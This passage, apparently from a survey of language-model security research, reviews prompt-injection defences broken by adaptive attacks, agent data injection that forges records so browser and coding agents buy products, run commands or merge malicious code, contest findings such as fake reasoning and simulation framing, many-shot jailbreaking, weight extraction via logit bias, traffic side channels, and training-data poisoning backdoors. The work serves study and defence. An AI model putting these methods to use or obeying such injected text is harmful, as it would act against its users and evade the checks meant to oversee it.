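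Jain and colleagues also found that letting the defender keep earlier rounds in its context window reduced the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% in another set of three scenarios. Many real attackers can avoid this defence by starting a new session or sending a new email.

An average over scenarios can also hide opposite weaknesses in different models. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret password in 30 of 60 battles, against 3 of 60 for Gemini. But Gemini accepted a paper because of forged claims in 26 of 60 battles, and Opus did so in none. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the main task over later additions cut successful attacks with forged claims from 13 of 45 to zero, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45. How good that defence looks therefore depends on which attacks the testers thought to include.

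The choice of attacker also matters. The best single attacking model found 24 distinct successful inputs against Gemini, and all three together found 53. Some of the gain must come from running three times as many battles, so this doesn't measure the effect of using different attackers. The scenarios involve no real tools, most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five battles, and an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

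### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers have often tested their published defences against weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for usually reusing a fixed set of old attack strings or running a generic automated attack on a small budget. They attacked twelve defences themselves, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each.

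Most of the twelve defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while reading text from an attacker. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, including some adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues also found success rates as low as 1% when they ran AgentDojo's stock attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

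They ran their own attacks in four ways, all following the same loop: propose some texts, score how close each came to working, and use the promising ones to propose more.

- The gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which changes of token would make the desired output more likely. The calculation usually points somewhere between tokens, so the attacker has to settle for a nearby real one. This makes the method unreliable, and the team used it against only one defence.
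- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a text, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on them. A second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The attack may query the target up to 800 times.
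- For the human attack, the team ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the automated results. Those for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Type | Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 99% |
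| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | All cases tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents in mind | 96% |
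| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | All cases tested |
| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 95% |

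The successful texts were mostly ordinary English. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a formality the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the attacker's task looks like a step towards it. Texts that beat the trained models often imitated a system prompt. One that beat a filter resembled a routine office notice, saying that company policy required the assistant to log a change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to block that text would probably block many genuine notices too.

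MELON runs the agent a second time, with a request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text it read, so MELON flags an injection. Without a description of how the defence worked, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. With a description, it soon found texts that told the model to ignore the attacker's task whenever it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

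Perhaps the most damaging result for the older tests is that AgentDojo's stock attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Anyone who tested a useless filter on GPT-5 Mini with the stock attack could therefore have reported a perfect score.

But the defences also did best on GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack's success rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them, which fits their other models better than GPT-5 Mini. The search varies a lot from run to run, so the difference may be partly chance. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

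With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. It also raised the median number of queries before an attack first succeeded from 13 to 46. That increase could still make the filter worthwhile if the operator can spot and block someone who keeps trying.

Between them, the human entrants beat every challenge in the contest. People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. However, hundreds of people took part, and the search attack had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search attack.

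In the contest, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the entrants' skill and effort probably varied between the two challenges.

The study has other limits. The attackers had generous resources and sometimes saw information that an outsider wouldn't, such as a filter's confidence score. The defences were tested on different benchmarks and against different attacks, so the table is not a ranking. Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of the test scenarios, the agent would fix its plan before reading the attacker's text, and the attacks would be guaranteed to fail. The results are strong evidence against relying on the twelve defences tested, but they don't cover every kind of defence.

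### Why image classifiers were easier to test

Before they turned to language models, researchers had spent a decade on a similar problem in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. In the standard version, the changed image must stay within a fixed mathematical distance of the original, and the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. With these rules, everyone can agree on which attacks are allowed and which of them worked.

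Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even this toy problem is still largely unsolved. They argue that security problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, so it has become difficult to tell whether the field is making progress.

Attacks on language models are hard to define. A prompt injection has no natural size limit, and an attacker can replace the whole text. Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgement. Success is clear enough when an agent sends money to a stranger, but much less clear when a chatbot gives a vague answer to a dangerous question.

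Training language models to resist attacks is hard because developers don't know which attacks to train against. Researchers made image models robust by generating the strongest attacks they could during training, but Nasr and colleagues note that the robustness held only for the type of attack used. For images, that type can be defined as every change below a certain size, but nobody has a comparable definition that covers every misleading email.

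Defences are harder to test for language models than for image models. Simple algorithms find attacks on image models far more reliably than people do, so a good algorithm is a serious test of a defence. In 2025, skilled people were still finding attacks on language models that algorithms missed. Automatic scoring can also go wrong. In one experiment, a reinforcement learning attacker was supposed to make a model print a chosen word, but it learned to raise its score by repeating the word many times in its own text. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

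Rando and colleagues made their argument in early 2025, and the later figures for Claude Opus 5 look like progress. Schneier on Security also describes them as progress, but says nobody can prevent prompt injection in general. The figures come from one benchmark, and the rate may not be as low for a different kind of attack. Designs such as CaMeL avoid part of the difficulty because their checks don't depend on judging what a text means.

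### Agent data injection

A defence can work very well against the attack it was built for and badly against a similar one. Many defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following instructions hidden in data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that needs no hidden instruction. The attacker instead forges facts that the agent relies on, such as who sent a message.

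Agents receive most information as structured records, with punctuation separating the fields. An email record, for example, has a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, where the sender can write anything. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one record followed by the start of another, with a trusted name in the second record's sender field. The mail software still processes this as one email, but the model may interpret it as two, the second from a trusted colleague.

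SQL injection used a similar trick, but it required exactly the right characters because databases follow fixed rules for where a field ends. Language models have no such rules, so the attack still works when software marks quotation marks inside a field as ordinary text, as it often does. Choi and colleagues tested several substitutes for the correct quotation marks on GPT-5.2, using records in JSON, a common data format. The attack succeeded in 41.8% of cases with the marked quotation marks and in 38.8% even with dollar signs. A defender therefore can't just remove a few dangerous characters. When the team removed a wide range of them, the success rate fell to 3.0% or less on JSON, but the models also became worse at ordinary questions, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

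They demonstrated three attacks on real products. The first worked on the browser agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. These agents give the model a summary of a web page in which every button has a number. An attacker posts a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the number that belongs to "Buy Now". When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model selects "Read More" to see more of them, and the agent clicks "Buy Now" and buys the product. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it gives each button a random identifier that an attacker can't easily predict.

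The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended. A stranger's comment contains a forged record of the maintainer recommending a command, and the agent runs it. In the other, a stranger submits malicious code with a description that imitates the record of a tool call. The forged record shows that the agent has already fetched the code and found something harmless, so the agent skips the real check and merges the malicious code.

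The coding agents ask for permission before they run such commands, but they show the user their reasoning with the request. By then the reasoning contains the forged fact, so the request looks legitimate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied.

Across six models, the forged records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON and 33.3% to 100% of those on web pages. Choi and colleagues tested defences by adding 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and running them against an agent using GPT-5.2.

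| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filters what the model reads | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted data away from the planning model | 25.0% |
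| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck did little better, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false information. By contrast, AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence.

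This contrast is partly due to the instruction injections being older. They were the benchmark's stock attacks, and they succeeded only 0.2% of the time even with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues had already shown, with GPT-5 Mini, that such a low rate can be a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is. The comparison shows that defences can stop nearly all the familiar attacks and still miss many of the new ones, but it doesn't establish that data injection is hundreds of times more effective than a good instruction injection.

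Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, as its design would suggest, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. The normal version did worse than it should have because a programming mistake removed the label showing a value's source when the model extracted that value from an untrusted record. Randomisation lowered success on ordinary tasks only to 83.3%, but it couldn't stop an attacker from adding a fake payment to a list the agent was going to total.

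Whether agent data injection is a new vulnerability class depends on how broadly the classes are defined. Choi and colleagues call it a new category of indirect prompt injection because the weakness lies in the boundary between trusted and untrusted data. Yet a forged sender fits easily under one of the five headings that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took from contextual integrity. A list with a heading as broad as "false claims about the source" would have covered agent data injection in advance, but a tester would not have learned from it to forge a button's number.

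### What contest entrants found

Public contests bring in more people than any research team can employ. An early example is HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition whose organisers described it in a 2023 publication. Nasr and colleagues cite it as one of the cases where people used creative trial and error to find attacks that automated methods had missed.

Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests, ran a much larger one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants had to make AI agents carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) lists $171,800 in prizes and counts 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with 62,000 successes (about 3.4%). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that between 15% and 50% of the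 attacks also worked on other models.

Gray Swan's next big contest on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, set a harder goal. Entrants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, the agent marks an urgent email about a contract as read and then leaves it out of its summary for the user. The contest drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse the data and gives similar rounded figures.

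Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, entrants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, entrants should have broken it in about 80% of the scenarios. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain some of the gap, but the pattern also suggests that Opus was easy to attack in a few scenarios and very hard in the rest.

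These rates don't translate directly into risk for a deployed product. Entrants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker often has to guess. The organisers also switched off the providers' separate filters. On the other hand, entrants could place text in only one spot and couldn't build up an attack over several turns.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A tester who practises on weak models may therefore learn little about strong ones. However, the Opus figures come from only 44 attacks, and entrants could reuse a successful idea on other models, which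 might inflate the transfer rates.

Attacks transferred between models less often in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. When they replayed message sequences from 62 successful battles, the sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and 11.8% of trials on a different model. The attacking models had adapted each sequence to a single defender, which may be why so few worked on other models.

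In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues also ran a contest in which entrants submitted programs instead of writing each attack by hand. The 21 attacking programs and 20 defending programs all used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 scored battles in the final rounds, about 20%. Success rates still varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs. A success rate measured on a model alone can therefore be a poor guide to how well a product built on it resists attack.

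The published analyses mostly describe variants of known attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena this was almost inevitable, because the organisers chose the harmful action and the place where the attacker's text would appear. An entrant could invent a new way of writing that text, but couldn't poison the training data or listen to encrypted traffic. A contest like this can't show that the list of attack channels is complete, however many people take part.

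Dziemian and colleagues sorted the entrants' methods into 27 strategies. The most successful was to insert fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the model to stop thinking critically came next, followed by offering rewards or threatening punishment. Researchers had long known about both. Fake punctuation and fake messages from the user were among the strategies that transferred best. Both are close to agent data injection, so entrants were using parts of that attack months before Choi and colleagues described it.

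Language models labelled the attacks, an algorithm grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and another model reduced these to a short list that the researchers checked. This sorting may have hidden more original attacks, because a rare method could easily have been placed under a broader heading.

Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the contest ended, so the entrants had not run out of attacks. The steady rate doesn't show that they kept finding new kinds, because rewording a successful text could count as another success. One person submitted a family of 63 almost identical attacks telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that entrant, the organisers might have missed one of the most widely effective attacks in the contest.

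Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. Developers have also begun to use it before releasing models. The company Reflection, for example, lists the Arena among the outside tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

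## Laboratory discoveries of untested attack surfaces

Researchers who choose their own targets can examine parts of a system that contests leave out. Six of their discoveries date from 2023 to 2025, and in each case companies had already been using the affected feature for months or years. How researchers made each discovery matters as much as what they found, because a method that anyone could have used earlier suggests that a better list of vulnerability classes was possible.

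### Glitch tokens

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by finding common strings in a large sample of text, then train the model on text that may be quite different. A string can be common enough in the sample to get its own token but rarely appear in the training text. The model then has an embedding for that token but has learned almost nothing about it.

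Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident. They were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, and clustered the token embeddings of GPT models as part of this work. To see what each cluster had in common, they looked up the token closest to its centre. They expected a relevant word, but the same few odd strings kept coming up, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

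The researchers found little through a web search, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it replied "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Most caused no trouble, but a few thousand looked suspect. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it could not repeat 374 of them properly. Many in one group of 241 were just fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so, including one that got the answer "You are a banana", made the models stall, insult the user or produce nonsense.

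Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokeniser's sample had included websites that OpenAI later left out of the training text. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, fits this explanation. It traces many of the strings to the software behind online shops, and SolidGoldMagikarp to a Reddit user. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) still gives rarity in training as the cause, and describes a larger 2024 study by Li and colleagues of 182,517 tokens across seven models.

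Glitch tokens are a fairly weak attack. Someone could put one in a web page to disrupt an assistant that reads it, but the original experiments did not steal or take control of anything. The tokens can also leak information about a model's origins. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a tweet, describes using models' reactions to such tokens to match instruction-following models with their base models.

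That tweet is dated 2 February 2023, and its author credits someone else with the token. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, an index page on the forum, dates the post by Rumbelow and Watkins to 5 February, so the first public demonstration is hard to date exactly. By 14 February OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, although Rumbelow and Watkins could still get very strange behaviour from one of OpenAI's older models. The problem still existed in 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed a repair for models whose weights can't be changed. The repair splits the affected text into different tokens.

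Testers could find these tokens without a deep theory of language models. A vocabulary is one of the few attack surfaces that a tester can list completely, and asking a model to repeat every entry is an easy test. The vocabulary had been in use since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but hardly anyone had thought to test it.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a user pastes in film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", the model will label the next review the same way. This ability is called in-context learning, and users often rely on it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used it to teach models to stop refusing harmful requests in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*.

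The attacker writes one long prompt containing an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The prompt ends with the question the attacker wants answered. Each invented question and answer is a "shot". The team used a model without safety training to generate hundreds of them.

The attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for several kinds of harmful request when it used five shots, but it worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, which had about 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all give the harmful answers.

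Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding shots follows a simple formula. If n is the number of shots, then on average

−log P(harmful answer) = Cn^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 16 shots the right-hand side is 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. With 64 shots it is 2, or about 14%, and with 256 it is 1, or about 37%. A tester who stopped at 16 would have little reason to worry.

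The same kind of formula describes how models improve at harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, as the number of examples grows. This suggests that the attack uses the mechanism behind ordinary in-context learning, an ability that developers had spent years trying to improve. Larger models tended to learn faster from examples, and they needed fewer shots before they gave harmful answers.

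It also explains why safety training helped so little. Further training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α, the speed of learning. In the example above, training that doubled C to 32 would lower the probability at 256 shots from 37% to 14%, but an attacker could restore it to 37% by using 1,024 shots if the context window is long enough to hold them.

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, and by the time of Anthropic's study some held a million or more. This growth led the Anthropic team to investigate long windows as an attack surface. Others had already published jailbreaks that used a few examples, and *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes the new attack as simple enough that somebody else would probably have found it soon. Wolf and colleagues had also argued in 2023 that a long enough run of bad text would make a model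 behave badly. There was therefore a basis for predicting the attack before long windows were available, but nobody had published a test at the new length.

In its plain form, the attack needs direct access to the model through an API, because consumer products like ChatGPT did not let users insert a fake conversation history. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge also can't write examples that already contain it. But examples on other subjects worked nearly as well if they were varied enough, while examples from one unrelated subject failed.

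Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it on 2 April 2024. Training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed the attack's success. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case reducing the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Later defences look promising, but they were tested on short prompts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) tested special training on a Llama model with a window of only 8,192 tokens. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested adding one example of a refusal to the end of prompts that averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens. Neither result is strong evidence about an attack of 70,000 tokens, and the original discovery gives reason to doubt that results from short prompts hold for long ones.

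Long contexts can also weaken refusals without any harmful examples, so a filter that looks for hundreds of invented answers would not detect such an attack. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that the position of a harmful request within a long, harmless text can determine whether the model complies. In its first experiments with agents, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to carry it out when the request was part of a long series of steps.

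### Recovering a model's final layer

The weights of a commercial model are a trade secret, and customers can usually reach the model only through an API, which lets their programs send it text and receive results. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that two ordinary API options were enough to reveal one layer of the weights.

The final step in a language model is mostly a multiplication. By then the model has condensed the prompt into a list of h numbers, g. It multiplies g by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

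z = Wg

Software then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the length of the condensed list, h. For example, l was about 100,000 in GPT-4, whereas h is typically a few thousand.

This difference in size lets an attacker work out h from the model's outputs. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each list of scores has five numbers, but it is always a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once the attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of those two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists from random prompts until every new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent lists is h. The same calculation also recovers W, except for an h × h transformation that the attacker can't determine from the outputs.

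Rounding errors make the count slightly imprecise, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much each new direction contributes. For five of six open models, the method found h exactly or was off by one. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and closer inspection showed that the model used only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

No commercial API returned the complete list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to encourage or discourage certain words. Carlini and colleagues combined the two. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed those four into the top five next to the usual favourite, R. If y is the log-probability that the API returns, the score of token i relative to R is

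zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for every group of four tokens gives the complete list for one prompt, up to a constant that doesn't matter.

With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the final layers of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both values. Finding h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team did not extract those models' final layers but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

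Earlier attempts to steal weights had mostly started at the input and worked upwards, which succeeded only on small, simple networks. Starting at the output turned the problem into linear algebra. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so finding it probably did not require a very rare insight.

Vulnerabilities that arise from a combination of options are hard to list in advance. Log-probabilities help customers judge how confident a model is, and logit bias helps them control its wording. A reviewer who examined each option separately could approve both. With 20 such options there are 190 pairs, and more combinations if three can interact. OpenAI had some warning, because in 2023 it had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with another option that repeated the prompt.

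OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers reported the attack. Forbidding the two options together makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker with logit bias alone can adjust the bias until the model outputs a different token, and work out the scores from the text. It is uncertain how far the restrictions still hold.

The damage is limited so far. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing one layer. They also saw no obvious way to recover the next, because the earlier layers are not linear. Their result matters mainly because it showed that a secret could leak through outputs that were working as documented.

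### Whisper Leak

Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the usual methods only add a fixed amount to the length of each message. Someone watching the network can therefore see how large each piece is and when it arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether these sizes and timings were enough to reveal what a user was asking about.

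They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question with a model's help. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Small random changes in spacing prevented the providers from returning a stored answer. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, and kept back a fifth of the money laundering questions for testing.

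The measure of success was AUPRC, which summarises how often a classifier's alarms are correct as it tries to catch more of the target conversations. Random guessing would score about 50%. In the paper's table, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models (the paper's text gives the threshold as 98%). The topic was somewhat harder to detect with Google's Gemini models, which had scores of 82% to 84%, and harder still with Amazon's Nova models, at 71% and 78%. Google was already sending many tokens in each message, though probably for convenience and not to prevent this attack.

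Real surveillance would be harder, because few people ask about any particular topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well an observer would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. For 17 models, they report that the observer could identify at least 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

That 100% comes from a small test. McDonald and Bar Or's other figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, and 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms among them. A single false alarm would imply a rate of about four in 10,000. Precision when catching 10% of target conversations would then fall from 100% to 2.3%, the figure they report for four other models. The test is therefore too small to distinguish an excellent surveillance tool from one whose alarms are nearly always wrong. McDonald and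 Bar Or also advise caution and note that real traffic is more varied. However, an observer could collect far more training data or watch the same person over many conversations.

The idea came from older research showing that the sizes and timings of encrypted messages could be used to guess which website someone was visiting. It was also not the first attack of its kind on language models. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used message sizes to work out the length of each token and then reconstruct plausible answers. Cloudflare responded in March of that year by adding random padding to its streamed replies. Other researchers published three more timing attacks the same year. A security engineer with a general knowledge of side channels could have listed streaming as a possible attack surface from the start.

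McDonald and Bar Or told providers about the attack in June 2025 and published their findings in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined and some never answered. The available fixes are only partial. In tests on GPT-4o mini, random padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake messages, which typically doubles or triples the traffic, reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless thought that padding probably made current attacks impractical.

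Observers can also use traffic to identify which model someone is talking to. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that rewording prompts reduced the accuracy of this attack from 93.2% to 69.5%. It recommends disguising the overall pattern of traffic, because observers can still use timings and bursts if only message sizes are hidden.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

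Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. An attacker might therefore plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers had known about this kind of poisoning for years, but they usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. An influential 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data.

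That assumption is comforting for developers of large models because it implies that the attack would become harder as models grew. A model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) might train on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 7,000 documents of the length used in the later study. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, the same percentage would be about 155,000 documents.

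Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption directly. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a short extract of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

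The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

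Other experiments showed the same pattern. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a Llama model (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful questions after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

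One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another possible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. However, when the team continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean data only, the backdoors slowly weakened.

Souly and colleagues discovered a mistake about how much effort data poisoning takes, though this class of attack was already well known. A risk assessment could have listed it and still dismissed it for large models. Earlier work had also suggested that attackers could get text into training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

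Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a deployed model. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses that last question. Backdoors planted in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived three later stages of training on clean data and still affected agents that used a command line. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to reveal the backdoors, because the models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and the larger poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for unpoisoned models. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training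 data, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough.

### Subliminal learning

Companies often fine-tune one model on text written by another because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. They can filter out anything harmful first. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a preference through text with no visible connection to that preference, and called this subliminal learning.

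In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the subliminal learning procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. A "student" model is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

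The original study grew out of research on how narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Later researchers have suggested two related explanations. One is that a model cannot make one token more likely without affecting others, so a preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks. The other is that the effect comes from the few places where the teacher chooses a different digit than the student would have. When researchers excluded those places from the training, the effect disappeared.

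Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Their experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are much smaller tables, α sets the strength of the correction and r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. A low rank forces the student to imitate the teacher's numbers with a crude change, and that change apparently brings the preference with it.

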